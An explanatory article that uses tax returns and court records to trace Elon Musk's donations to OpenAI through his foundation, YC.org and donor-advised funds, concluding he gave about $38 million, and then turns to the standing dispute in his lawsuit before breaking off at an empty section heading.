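# Musk Foundation tax returns and the records of Elon Musk's gifts to OpenAI

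## What do tax filings reveal about a donor's gifts, and what do they leave out?

The Musk Foundation is a private foundation, a charity that normally gets its money from one person, family or company. Elon Musk, its president, founded it with his brother Kimbal in 2001. OpenAI, Inc., now called the OpenAI Foundation, is the nonprofit that Musk, Sam Altman and others started in December 2015 to do artificial intelligence research. In 2023 Musk said he had given OpenAI about $100 million, but in his 2024 complaint against OpenAI he put the sum at "more than $44 million". OpenAI's published figure is "less than $45M", and the figure at the 2026 trial was about $38 million.

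Personal tax returns are confidential in the United States, so the public can't check a claimed gift by looking up the donor's return. But anyone can read the annual returns of the charities that handled the money. Private foundations file Form 990-PF. Most other sizable charities, including OpenAI, file Form 990, and the public version of that form contains much less information about donors.

### The two forms

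The Musk Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* (Form 990-PF) for 2024 reports that the foundation held $14.73 billion at the end of that year, including $14.08 billion in corporate stock. The foundation paid out $474,325,312 in grants, and the return lists each one with the recipient's name and address, the purpose and the amount. The largest is $205,784,489 to a school charity called The Foundation, which has the same post office box as the Musk Foundation. The smallest is $10,000 to Girls in Robotics. The attached schedule of contributors, Schedule B, lists only Elon Musk, who gave 178,000 Tesla shares worth $73,911,830 on December 31.

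Musk's gifts to the foundation and the foundation's gifts to other charities can be years apart. In 2023 the Musk Foundation reported receiving no contributions but made $236.6 million in grants. A statement that Musk gave money therefore often means that a foundation he had funded earlier gave it.

OpenAI's Form 990 for 2023, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, lists $5,023,159 in contributions and grants, up from $1,611 the year before. That line does not show how many donors gave the money.

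OpenAI must tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) who its large donors are. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) require foundations and other charities to report the name and address of anyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year, with an exception for some publicly supported charities. Anyone may inspect a private foundation's Schedule B in full. Other charities may withhold donors' names and addresses, but must release the amounts and descriptions of the gifts unless those details would clearly identify the giver. This difference comes from section 6104(b) of the tax code, which, the Journal of Accountancy explains, does not authorize the IRS to disclose a contributor's name and address unless the recipient is a private foundation.

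Under the exception, a charity that draws at least a third of its support from the public has to list on the schedule only donors who gave more than 2 percent of that year's contributions (and at least $5,000). In the IRS's example, a charity that received $700,000 in contributions doesn't have to list a donor who gave $11,000, because the cutoff is $14,000. A charity that received $300 million could leave out a donor who gave $5 million.

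Some filings have no Schedule B to redact. On its return for 2024, OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had to complete one. Its contributions that year totaled $4,433, so no donor could have reached the $5,000 threshold.

Even the IRS's unredacted copy of the schedule does not have to name the person who originally supplied the money. The instructions count exempt organizations as contributors, so a charity that receives a check from another charity lists the giving charity.

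The total contributions reported on a charity's Form 990 can help check a claim about a large gift, because no single donor can have given more than all donors combined. This limit is slightly imprecise, since the total excludes donated services and any money that someone else spent on the charity's behalf.

### Donor-advised funds and fiscal sponsors

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity known as the sponsoring organization. The charitable arms of Fidelity and Vanguard run such accounts on a large scale. The donor transfers cash or shares to the sponsoring organization, which then owns them. (Whether Musk also gave up any legal rights by giving up ownership became an issue in his lawsuit.) The donor takes the tax deduction for the year of that transfer, even if the money stays in the account for a decade. At some point the donor recommends a grant to a particular charity. The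 sponsoring organization usually agrees, but it doesn't have to. Form 990 describes the donor's right as "the right to provide advice". If the sponsoring organization agrees, it pays the charity with its own money, and the donor gets no second deduction.

When a donor gives through a donor-advised fund, the sponsoring organization files Form 990. It includes the original gift in a very large contributions total, and the public copy need not name the donor. A schedule lists each US organization to which the sponsor paid more than $5,000, but it combines the grants from all accounts into one sum for each recipient and doesn't show which account holder suggested a grant.

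If a private foundation puts money into a donor-advised fund, its tax return shows that payment. The Musk Foundation listed a $25 million grant to Fidelity Charitable in 2023, with the purpose "for support of public charities". In 2024 it listed two more, of $25,000,000 and $10,003,643. In both years it answered "Yes" when asked whether it had paid money into a donor-advised fund over which the foundation or an insider had advisory privileges. The form requires an attached statement in that case, but the 2023 copy on GuideStar, a website that publishes charities' returns, doesn't have one, so readers can't trace the $25 million beyond Fidelity Charitable.

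A new project may not have its own tax exemption yet, and until it does, donors generally can't deduct gifts to it. An existing charity can act as its fiscal sponsor and accept gifts for it, as YC.org, a charity linked to the start-up investor Y Combinator, did for OpenAI. The sponsor owns the money and must make sure it goes to charitable purposes. The donor deducts the gift in the year the sponsor receives it.

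A fiscal sponsor that receives a gift for a project may pass the money to the project as a grant, in which case the project's name should appear on the sponsor's grant schedule. If the sponsor instead runs the project in-house and pays the salaries and bills itself, there is no grant to list, and the money never appears as a contribution on the project's own later returns. If the donor was a foundation, its Form 990-PF lists the sponsor as the recipient, so a reader can connect the grant with the project only by knowing about the arrangement or finding a hint of it in the stated purpose.

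### The yearly minimum

Private foundations have to distribute roughly 5 percent of their investment assets each year. The base for the calculation is an average over the year, which makes a big difference for a foundation that mostly owns Tesla stock. Five percent of the Musk Foundation's year-end assets in 2024 would have been about $737 million. The actual requirement was $446 million, and the Musk Foundation worked it out like this:

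1. Average securities and cash over the year came to $9,045,860,884.
2. Subtracting 1.5 percent, which the rules treat as cash for running the charity, left $8,910,172,971.
3. Five percent of that is $445,508,649.
4. Subtracting $286,195 of tax on investment income and adding back a $1,000,000 grant that a recipient had returned gave $446,222,454.

A foundation has until the end of the following year to distribute the amount required for the current one, or it faces a 30 percent tax on the shortfall. New payments go first toward the previous year's remainder. The Musk Foundation has been running about a year behind. In 2023 it distributed $236.6 million against a requirement of $424.0 million, and $234.4 million of that covered the remainder of its 2022 requirement. It paid the rest of its 2023 requirement during 2024, then carried an unpaid $393.6 million into 2025. A report that a foundation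 "gave less than required" in some year can therefore be accurate even if no penalty is due.

Foundations can also build up credit by paying more than the minimum, and the credit lasts five years. In 2020 the Musk Foundation met part of its requirement with credit left over from 2016.

Grants to donor-advised funds count toward the minimum. The foundation's qualifying distributions for 2023 were its grants, including the $25 million to Fidelity Charitable, plus $23,960 of expenses. The money counted as soon as Fidelity Charitable received it, and federal law sets no date by which a donor-advised fund must pass money on to a working charity. Without that grant, the foundation would have been about $22.8 million short of paying out its 2022 remainder by the deadline, unless it had given the money to someone else.

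### One gift, four routes

Suppose a donor wants to get $5 million to a young research charity. The charity receives $20 million that year from all sources, so a $5 million gift is well above the 2 percent cutoff for Schedule B. In the last row of the table, the charity is still waiting for its tax exemption when the donor gives, and the fiscal sponsor passes the money on once the charity has its exemption.

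| Route | Returns on the giving side | Research charity's Form 990 | What an outsider can establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal gift | None that is public | $5 million within the total, and an entry without a name on Schedule B | Someone gave $5 million |
| Donor's private foundation | Form 990-PF names the charity and the amount | Same | The foundation gave $5 million, and when |
| Donor-advised fund | Sponsoring organization's Form 990 shows its combined grants to the charity | Same | The sponsoring organization gave at least $5 million, on unknown advice |
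| Fiscal sponsor | Sponsor's Form 990 shows a $5 million grant to the charity | Same | The sponsor passed on $5 million from unknown donors |

The charity's own return looks the same whichever route the gift takes. Only the foundation route leaves a public record that leads back to the donor, and that record is of the foundation's gift. The donor took the deduction when the money went into the foundation, perhaps years before the charity received it.

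A donor can also combine these routes. If the donor's foundation pays $5 million into a donor-advised fund, and the fund's sponsoring organization pays it to the research charity, the same $5 million appears on three organizations' returns. Someone who adds up the entries will get $15 million, while someone who looks only for grants from the foundation to the charity will find none.

A gift's absence from the returns is weak evidence that the donor never made it. The returns are much better at ruling out gifts that are too big, because a gift can't exceed the total contributions the recipient reported.

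### Where to find the returns

ProPublica's free database of nonprofit filings has the Musk Foundation's returns and, on its *Openai Inc* page, OpenAI's returns from 2016 to 2024. A foundation must also give copies of its returns, with all schedules and attachments, to anyone who asks, but only for the past three years, according to the Council on Foundations' *Public Disclosure of Form 990-PF*. Readers now depend on archives for returns from OpenAI's early period.

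The Musk Foundation signed its return for 2023 on November 14, 2024, and its return for 2024 on November 17, 2025, so a grant made in January can take almost two years to become public.

A search under the Musk Foundation's present tax number, 85-2133087, will miss any grant the foundation made during OpenAI's first four and a half years. The first return under that number covers a period beginning on July 21, 2020. According to a note attached to that return, today's foundation is the survivor of a merger with an older Musk Foundation, a California corporation, whose assets it took over in 2020. The older foundation's number was 77-0587507, which the Musk Foundation (2021) used for the 2019 return. Any earlier grants will be in the returns under that number.

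## What did reporters find in the Musk Foundation's returns, and could Musk have given $100 million?

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it said its donors had "committed $1 billion". That figure covered all the donors, including Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon Web Services. Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman had originally planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wrote in an email, "We need to go with a much bigger number than $100M." OpenAI published the email during its dispute with Musk, and Fortune (2024) quoted it.

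Some journalists have since described the $1 billion as Musk's own pledge, including Brown (2019) in *OpenAI*, an article for the website Inverse. *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, a Bloomberg Government report from the 2026 trial, also describes Musk as committing to as much as $1 billion. By the end of 2020, all the donors together had given the nonprofit about $133 million, or 13 percent of the $1 billion.

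Musk's claims about how much he had actually given came later. On March 15, 2023, he posted that he was confused about how "a non-profit to which I donated ~$100M" had become a for-profit worth $30 billion, as Fortune (2023) reported. A week later he said he had "donated the first $100 million to OpenAI when it was a non-profit". In May he told CNBC that he wasn't sure of the exact number but it was "on the order of $50 million". The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, printed the last two statements.

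CCStartup suggested that Musk lowered his figure because of an investigation by the technology news site TechCrunch. Musk spoke to CNBC on a Tuesday and TechCrunch published the next day, so the article itself can't have prompted the change, though questions from its reporter might have.

### The two grants of 2016

Reporters had examined the Musk Foundation's returns by January 2019, when the Guardian published an investigation of Musk's philanthropy. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's (2019) summary of the investigation, the foundation made only two grants in 2016, worth $47.8 million together. That was almost nine-tenths of the roughly $54 million it had given away in 15 years.

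The smaller grant was $10 million to YC.org, which Altman ran and whose stated mission was to make grants to other charities. Later that year YC.org gave $10 million to OpenAI. OpenAI could not receive a charitable gift directly, Brown explained, because the IRS had not yet recognized its tax exemption. Most of YC.org's revenue came from the Musk Foundation, so it had little other money for a $10 million grant. The amounts and timing strongly suggest that the two payments were linked. OpenAI (2025) later confirmed the route in an October 2025 motion for summary judgment (a request that the court decide claims without a trial), which described YC as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor and listed it among the organizations through which Musk's money had come.

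The other grant in 2016 went to a donor-advised fund at Vanguard Charitable. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles nonprofits and their funders, puts it at $37,798,322. This is close to the roughly $38 million that the parties used at the 2026 trial, but only by coincidence. The trial figure covers money that reached OpenAI by any route, while the $37.8 million is what the foundation paid into one account in one year, whether or not it went on to OpenAI.

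The Guardian couldn't trace the Vanguard money any further. Nonprofit Quarterly objected at the time to the foundation using a donor-advised fund to meet its payout requirement, and quoted a proposal by Ray Madoff, a law professor, that Congress stop counting such payments toward the yearly minimum. According to OpenAI's motion, Musk gave to two donor-advised funds, at Vanguard and Fidelity, which later donated to OpenAI, but nobody reading the returns in 2019 could have known that.

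The foundation had so much to give because Musk had donated Tesla shares worth about $255 million. The sources differ by a year on when he gave them. Nonprofit Quarterly puts the gift in the year before the two grants. Quartz, which assembled nearly two decades of the foundation's returns for an October 2020 article, reports that the foundation was down to $57,000 in 2015 and received 1.2 million Tesla shares the next year. The foundation's accounting year probably covered parts of two calendar years, which would also explain why Quartz's totals run to 2018 although its newest return was for tax year 2017. The dates of the foundation's grants may therefore be off by several months when matched to OpenAI's calendar-year returns.

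Quartz also found that the foundation gave away an average of $493,801 a year between 2002 and 2015, much of it in small grants to Musk's favorite causes, and a total of $65 million between 2016 and 2018. YC.org received $10 million, and the donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity received about $50 million between them. These three recipients account for 86 percent of all the giving Quartz found.

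Subtracting the Vanguard grant from that $50 million leaves about $12 million for Fidelity. Impala's *Musk Foundation*, a page on a data site for fundraisers, lists a total of $20.7 million for Fidelity, perhaps because it includes a later return. By either figure, the older foundation gave at least five times as much to donor-advised funds as to YC.org.

### The Future of Life Institute and the later grants

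In 2015, Musk also pledged $10 million to another AI organization, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from powerful technologies. Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation*, a profile for fundraisers, states that the foundation donated this money in 2015. The foundation's returns rule that out, because they show that it gave an average of $493,801 a year from 2002 to 2015. That adds up to $6.9 million to all recipients over the 14 years, less than the pledge.

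The foundation didn't pay the full pledge over the next few years either. Its only grants in 2016 went to YC.org and Vanguard. Of the $65 million it gave from 2016 to 2018, those two grants accounted for $47.8 million, and about $12 million went to Fidelity. That leaves roughly $5 million for all other recipients, which would have covered only about half the pledge even if all of it had gone to FLI.

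Musk must therefore have paid most or all of the $10 million personally or through some other intermediary, such as a donor-advised fund. The foundation's returns can't show which, or in what years FLI received the money. Gifts to OpenAI could likewise be missing from the returns, since Musk could publicly promise $10 million to a charity and pay it without the payment appearing there.

The returns list a later grant to FLI of $4 million in 2021, out of about $160 million in grants that year, according to Fortune (2022). St. Jude Children's Research Hospital got $55 million and the X Prize Foundation $54 million. The Musk Foundation's returns for the second half of 2020 and for 2024 list no grants to FLI or OpenAI.

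Donor-advised funds have continued to receive large sums from the foundation, though a much smaller share of its giving than in 2016. Inside Philanthropy's *Elon Musk Sent Most of His Charitable Dollars in 2022* reported that the foundation sent $36 million to a Fidelity account that year. Its two Fidelity grants in 2024 totaled $35.0 million. The table lists the grants to donor-advised funds, YC.org and FLI for which both a year and an amount are on record. It omits the older foundation's payments to Fidelity because Impala gives only their total.

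| Year | Recipient | Amount | Share of that year's grants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Vanguard Charitable | $37,798,322 | 79% |
| 2016 | YC.org | $10 million | 21% |
| 2021 | Future of Life Institute | $4 million | 2.5% |
| 2022 | Fidelity Charitable | $36 million | 22% |
| 2023 | Fidelity Charitable | $25 million | 11% |
| 2024 | Fidelity Charitable | $35,003,643 | 7% |

Almost none of the money from 2022 onward can have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit. The nonprofit received negligible contributions in 2022 and 2024, and the $5.0 million it received in 2023 is a small part of what the foundation paid to Fidelity. Any large gifts from Musk must have come before 2022.

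### The most Musk could have given

OpenAI's motion puts the charitable contributions it received from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, citing its tax filings. The yearly figures on ProPublica's page add up to the same amount:

| Year | Contributions from all donors | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $13,784,637 | $13,784,637 |
| 2017 | $33,228,555 | $47,013,192 |
| 2018 | $49,917,797 | $96,930,989 |
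| 2019 | $33,580,000 | $130,510,989 |
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $133,172,450 |

OpenAI received less than $5,000 over the next two years, so its total was still $133.2 million when Musk made his claims in March 2023.

This total alone does not rule out a gift of $100 million, but it makes Musk's claim to have given "the first $100 million" look very doubtful. Taken literally, the claim is true only if Musk gave every dollar OpenAI received through the end of 2018, plus another $3.1 million in 2019.

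There was at least one such gift if TechStory, a business news site, is right that Altman gave $3,784,637. TechStory isn't a strong source, but Altman's gift and YC.org's $10 million add up to exactly $13,784,637, the total on OpenAI's return for 2016. Either those were the only contributions that year, or someone calculated Altman's gift by subtracting YC.org's from the total. If they were the only contributions, Musk can't have given more than $10 million in 2016.

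The running totals also limit what Musk could have given before he left OpenAI's board on February 21, 2018. By the end of 2017, OpenAI had received $47.0 million from all donors. To reach $100 million, Musk would have needed to give at least $53 million after 2017, most of it probably after he left the board. OpenAI announced when he left that he would "continue to donate", so the timing alone doesn't rule out a total of $100 million.

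TechCrunch's investigation, by the reporter Mark Harris, set a tighter limit by taking account of other donors. According to CCStartup, Harris started with the $133.2 million and subtracted the money that had come from sources other than Musk. This left a maximum of about $57 million for Musk, which means that the subtracted gifts came to roughly $76 million. The reasoning is easier to see if the total is split into parts:

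*Musk's gifts = total contributions − identified gifts from others − gifts from unidentified donors*

OpenAI reported receiving $133.2 million, including $76 million from other identified donors. Musk therefore gave at most about $57 million, and less if any of the remainder came from other sources. If he had given $100 million, OpenAI would have received at least $176 million, about $43 million more than it reported.

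This refutation would hold even if Harris had made fairly large mistakes. He may have counted some of Musk's money as somebody else's, which could easily happen when gifts go through intermediaries. For example, YC gave OpenAI another $16 million in 2017, and Harris attributed at least $5 million of that to Musk. If the other $11 million was also Musk's and Harris listed it under gifts from others, the maximum would rise to $68 million. A total of $100 million would be possible only if misattributed gifts came to at least $43 million.

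Musk might also have paid for things that weren't counted in OpenAI's contributions. Bloomberg Government reports that he paid the rent on an office building for OpenAI, and a total that leaves out donated services and other people's spending could have missed some support of this kind. But such support would have to account for another $43 million, which is more than OpenAI's total reported expenses for 2016 and 2017 ($39.9 million, including salaries).

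Shifting the missing money to OpenAI's for-profit side doesn't account for it either. The $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019 went to a subsidiary, so it isn't in the nonprofit's contributions, and in principle a payment by Musk to that subsidiary wouldn't be either. But Musk claimed to have donated to a nonprofit. When Altman sent him a draft announcement of the subsidiary in March 2019, Musk asked him to state explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in it, according to OpenAI's motion.

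### The least he could have given

Harris also added up the gifts that the filings connect to Musk and found "only around $15 million of donations that can be traced definitively back to Musk", according to the Tribune. LatestLY (2023) breaks this total into the $10 million that went through YC.org in 2016 and at least $5 million of the $16 million that YC gave in 2017.

"Definitively" is too strong for the whole $15 million, because LatestLY's account describes $5 million of it only as "likely" Musk's. The foundation's returns don't connect him to that $5 million. Quartz found $10 million in grants to YC.org through 2018, all from the 2016 grant. If Musk supplied part of YC's 2017 money, he must have done so personally or through a donor-advised fund. The tax filings alone support only the first $10 million. If all of YC's 2017 money was Musk's, the minimum would be $26 million.

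### The money in between

The tax filings are therefore consistent with Musk having given OpenAI between about $15 million and $57 million. His estimate to CNBC of around $50 million falls within that range, but so would $20 million.

Musk gave the full $57 million only if he was every donor whom Harris failed to identify, so the maximum is unreliable as an estimate. An unidentified $5 million could be from Musk or from someone nobody has ever connected with OpenAI, and OpenAI's public returns would look the same either way.

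OpenAI's figures suggest that other donors supplied part of the unidentified money. In March 2024, OpenAI put Musk's gifts at under $45 million and everyone else's at over $90 million, Fortune reported. Harris had identified about $76 million from others, so they must have given at least $14 million more that he couldn't attribute. Subtracting $90 million from the total in the tax filings lowers the maximum for Musk from $57 million to about $43 million. This assumes OpenAI's statement and its tax returns count gifts in the same way. OpenAI published the statement in response to a lawsuit by Musk, when it had an interest in making his contribution look small.

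Without OpenAI's own account, the returns don't narrow the range much. The minimum and maximum are $42 million apart, and by 2018 the Musk Foundation had put about $50 million into donor-advised funds. That was enough to cover the difference, but the fund sponsors could also have sent the money to hundreds of other charities.

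## How much did the lawsuit's payment records show that Musk gave?

The tax returns are consistent with a total anywhere from about $15 million to $57 million. Records of Musk's individual payments, which came out in his lawsuit, narrowed that range. By the trial, both sides accepted a total of about $38 million, roughly $6 million less than Musk had alleged when he first sued.

### From $44 million to $38 million

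In his first complaint, filed in state court on February 29, 2024, Musk put his contributions at "more than $44 million". Five days later, OpenAI (2024) replied in a blog post that the nonprofit had raised "less than $45M from Elon and more than $90M from other donors".

OpenAI's figure does little to confirm Musk's own claim, because it is only an upper limit, and $38 million is also less than $45 million. OpenAI may have picked the first round number above Musk's claim. If both sides were counting the gifts in OpenAI's tax returns, they can't both have been right, because the post and the $133.2 million total in the returns leave at most about $43 million for Musk. If Musk gave $38 million, the others gave about $95 million, which fits OpenAI's post.

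Musk dropped the state case in June 2024 and sued in federal court in August. His first amended federal complaint alleged that he gave more than $44 million "in cash alone" over five years, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* reported that he was still alleging nearly $45 million in May 2025. The later complaint adds little evidence because the judge had allowed changes to only a few claims. Musk (2025) noted in *Second Amended Complaint* that his only other changes were to fix grammar and cross-references and delete references to dismissed claims and parties.

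In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 15, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California put Musk's donations at approximately $38 million, the lower figure. She cited exhibits from both sides and included the figure in a section of facts that she described as undisputed unless otherwise noted. In the public copy of its October 2025 motion, OpenAI had blacked out the text right after the $133.2 million total.

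Neither the judge's order nor Bloomberg Government's report of Musk's testimony explains the missing $6 million. The original figure may have been an estimate that the payment records didn't support. Gifts in kind can't account for the difference, since Musk had alleged more than $44 million in cash alone.

### Five quarterly payments and four years of rent

The judge described the $38 million as including "$5 million per quarter from 2016 to 2017" and $12.7 million for OpenAI's office space from September 2016 to September 2020. Musk can't have paid $5 million in all eight quarters, because that would come to $40 million before any rent. Subtracting the rent leaves $25.3 million, which is five payments plus $0.3 million that could easily be rounding. Darrow's *Looking Past Valuation Headlines*, a company blog post analyzing the damages claim, also counts five quarterly grants.

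Two of the five payments would match the $10 million that YC.org passed on to OpenAI in 2016. The other three would then fall in 2017, before Musk stopped paying. On September 20 of that year, while arguing with his cofounders about creating a for-profit company, he emailed them that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until they made a firm commitment to stay. He later testified in a deposition that he had begun to suspect he was being "swindled". According to OpenAI, Reid Hoffman then covered salaries and operations.

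The US District Court for the Northern District of California put Musk's payments after he left the board in February 2018 at "just under $10 million", all for office space. He had therefore given about $28 million by the time he left, including roughly $2.7 million in rent. He made his last payment on September 14, 2020.

If Musk paid the later rent in equal monthly amounts, he paid about $2.9 million of it in 2020. OpenAI reported $2.7 million in contributions from all donors that year, so either the payments weren't quite equal or OpenAI didn't count all of them as 2020 contributions. Still, Musk was probably the nonprofit's main donor in 2020, more than two years after he left its board.

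Any calculation of Musk's share depends on whether the $133.2 million includes the rent. That figure should include most or all of the rent, because the judge wrote that the whole $38 million went through donor-advised funds and YC.org, which then provided it to OpenAI.

### Birchall's testimony

Jared Birchall, Musk's personal money manager, testified on April 30, 2026, right after Musk. Courthouse News reported that he described quarterly payments of $5 million lasting "about one year", along with payments for office space in San Francisco. His description is consistent with five quarterly payments, since five quarters is a little over a year.

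Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that the lawyers showed a summary of about 60 donations to OpenAI. Birchall said that Musk had directed the donations and that he himself had helped carry out all of them. Lopatto thought Musk's lawyers had called Birchall mainly to get the financial documents into the record.

Monthly rent payments could account for most of the sixty donations. One a month from September 2016 through September 2020 would make 49, and the five large quarterly payments would bring the total to 54.

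Birchall testified that Musk had directed the donations, which public tax returns don't show. Birchall worked for Musk and so had a reason to support his case, but OpenAI's lawyers did not dispute the total.

One question at trial was who had received four Teslas as a gift. In 2017 Musk had offered free Teslas to Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and leading researcher, and to others at OpenAI. Birchall was asked about a confirmation document that listed the cars' donation values. Both sides had agreed before trial that the donation was to OpenAI, which, Lopatto wrote, conflicted with Musk's testimony earlier that day. Musk had also told the jury that he got no discount on the cars. Even at $150,000 each, the four would add only $600,000 to his contributions.

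### "In strict monetary terms"

The day before Birchall testified, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk to confirm that he never contributed $1 billion. Musk first talked about losing trust in the team around 2017. When Savitt repeated the question, Musk said he had contributed his reputation and ideas, and that without him OpenAI "would not exist". After the judge told him to answer, Musk said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," Bloomberg Government reported. That is less than 4 percent of $1 billion and well under half of the $100 million he had claimed on X in 2023.

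Whether Musk promised $1 billion depends on how one reads the 2015 email in which he urged his cofounders to announce a bigger number and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he had "pledged $1 billion in donations". That slightly exaggerates his offer, which was to make up a shortfall, and the passage that OpenAI published has no deadline. Still, other donors gave only about $95 million through 2020, so Musk would have had to give about $905 million to reach the announced $1 billion.

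When the founders were discussing a for-profit company in 2017, a draft ownership table assumed that Musk would invest $100 million in it, according to OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026). He never made that investment. He may have had this plan in mind in 2023, but that is only a guess, and the money would have been an investment rather than a donation.

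Musk's point about his other contributions is reasonable, but they are hard to value. His lawyers listed recruiting, business contacts, advice on running a start-up, and prestige, all of which a new research lab competing with Google for staff would have needed. Musk's damages expert, the financial economist C. Paul Wazzan, called them "very valuable." When asked at his deposition how much of his estimate came from the donations, he replied, "All of it is attributed to all of it." He never calculated the value of the nonmonetary contributions separately from the money.

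Wazzan also credited Musk with recruiting Sutskever and another researcher, Durk Kingma, though he admitted at the deposition that he didn't know who Kingma was. But at trial Savitt pointed out that Musk had helped Tesla hire the scientist Andrej Karpathy away from OpenAI.

### Did Musk supply 60 percent of the seed money?

Belanger (2026), in the Ars Technica article *Elon Musk accused of making up math to squeeze $134B from OpenAI*, described Musk's $38 million as roughly 60 percent of OpenAI's seed funding. That would put the seed funding at about $63 million, but OpenAI received $133.2 million in total through 2020, and $38 million is 29 percent of that. Altman testified that Musk gave 28 percent of the nonprofit's funding from 2015 to 2020, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*.

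The 60 percent figure makes more sense given the period Wazzan used. He estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75 percent of the nonprofit's value, and Musk sought between $79 billion and $134 billion based on that analysis. One of the estimate's four factors was Musk's share of the financial contributions "prior to his departure in 2018", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). The 2018 cutoff leaves out most of what other donors gave, but also almost $10 million of Musk's rent payments.

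Neither the judge's order nor OpenAI's reply includes the dollar amounts behind Wazzan's percentage. The tax returns and the payment records come very close to reproducing it, however:

| Period | Musk | All donors | Musk's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016–2017 | about $28 million | $47.0 million | 60% |
| 2018–2020 | just under $10 million | $86.2 million | under 12% |
| 2016–2020 | about $38 million | $133.2 million | 29% |

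The first row includes all of Musk's payments up to his departure in February 2018, but other donors' gifts only to the end of 2017, because the returns report only annual totals. If other donors gave $5 million in the first seven weeks of 2018, his share when he left was 54 percent.

Musk probably supplied 55 to 60 percent of OpenAI's money while he was on its board, or about $28 million. Pairing that percentage with $38 million mixes two periods, because the larger figure includes Musk's rent payments through 2020, while the percentage leaves out nearly all the money that other people gave in the same years.

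Musk's complaint also contained a vaguer version of the claim, that he had provided the majority of OpenAI's funding in its "first several years". This is true of the first two years, but by the end of 2018 OpenAI had received $96.9 million, and Musk's share would be only 39 percent even if he had already paid the full $38 million.

Wazzan stopped counting donations when Musk left, arguing that the earlier ones were seed funding and "more important to OpenAI's success" than money that came after the organization was established. This argument has some merit, because early donors took a bigger risk and later ones might never have appeared if the lab had failed in its first year. But OpenAI objected that he cited no study or other evidence for the cutoff. When its lawyers asked him when OpenAI had become established, he called it "sort of a continuum". If so, there is no obvious reason to stop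 at Musk's resignation, and a later cutoff would have lowered Musk's share considerably.

OpenAI's lawyers also complained that Wazzan hadn't compared Musk with anyone else, and Wazzan had admitted that he hadn't "parsed out" the contributions of the nonprofit's other donors, or of Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. This hardly matters for the money, because calculating Musk's percentage requires only the amount he gave and the total from all donors. The objection is much stronger for the nonmonetary contributions, because they have no total to divide by.

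Wazzan's estimate relied heavily on those contributions, though he never put a dollar value on them. His other inputs were Musk's 60 percent share of early donations, the 51.2 percent stake that Musk would have had under the 2017 proposal, and Musk's stake of about 53 percent in xAI, his own AI company. None of these three figures is above 60 percent, so any part of the estimate between 60 and 75 percent had to come from the contributions.

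Gonzalez Rogers let him testify anyway. She ruled that his method was reliable enough for a jury to hear, and that complaints about cherry-picked factors concerned how much weight the testimony deserved. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* quotes her as saying of the report, "Do I find it convincing? Not really, not particularly persuasive."

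## Did it matter in court that the money went through intermediaries?

All of Musk's roughly $38 million reached OpenAI through other charities. In October 2025 OpenAI argued that this alone defeated his main claim, breach of charitable trust. In a charitable trust, the recipient of donated property has a legal duty to use it for a stated charitable purpose. Musk claimed that OpenAI had breached this duty by turning itself into a for-profit business. The judge rejected the argument about intermediaries in January 2026. Musk lost four months later because he had sued too late.

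### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI told the court that Musk "did not make" the donations he was suing over. It said he had given the money, in return for a tax benefit, to YC.org and to donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, which later gave it to OpenAI. OpenAI argued that Musk therefore had no legal interest left in the money and lacked standing, the right to bring a particular claim in court.

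OpenAI also disputed that Musk was the settlor, the person who creates a trust. It argued that if the gifts had created a trust at all, the settlors were Vanguard, Fidelity and YC, because they owned the money when they gave it.

Its main authority was *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind trial judges in California. Judge Milan Smith wrote the court's opinion, and Judge Daniel Bress wrote a separate one. Philip Pinkert opened a donor-advised fund at Schwab Charitable in 2007. He later sued, saying it paid excessive fees to its affiliated brokerage and picked needlessly expensive investments, which left him less money to direct to charities. He said this impaired a property right he had kept in the account, hurt his reputation as a giver, and limited how strongly he could express his values.

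The Ninth Circuit held that Pinkert lacked standing under Article III, which requires anyone suing in federal court to have suffered a concrete injury. Under Schwab's policies, Pinkert had kept only the right to give nonbinding advice, and he didn't allege that Schwab had refused to listen to it. The court left open whether that right counted as property. It rejected the claims about reputation and expression because Pinkert hadn't described any planned gift that the fees would prevent. It did not decide whether he had standing under California law.

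OpenAI understandably thought this case decisive, since Musk had used the same kind of account under the same tax rules and had given up the same control. The sentence that helped OpenAI most, that Pinkert "gave up title to and control of his donation" in return for a tax deduction, comes from Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler's trial court ruling. Tax Notes' *Donor Lacks Standing to Sue Over Management of Donor-Advised Fund* (2021) reproduces that ruling in full. Gonzalez Rogers's order mistakenly attributes the sentence to the Ninth Circuit. The source matters because one trial judge's reasoning does not bind another, and the Ninth Circuit had affirmed Beeler on narrower grounds.

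OpenAI considered Musk's position even weaker than Pinkert's, because Pinkert had sued the charity he gave to, while Musk was suing a charity that had received the money from someone else. According to OpenAI, no court had ever let a donor to a donor-advised fund or fiscal sponsor bring a charitable trust claim against the eventual recipient. Gonzalez Rogers didn't cite such a case in her ruling.

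### The judge's answer

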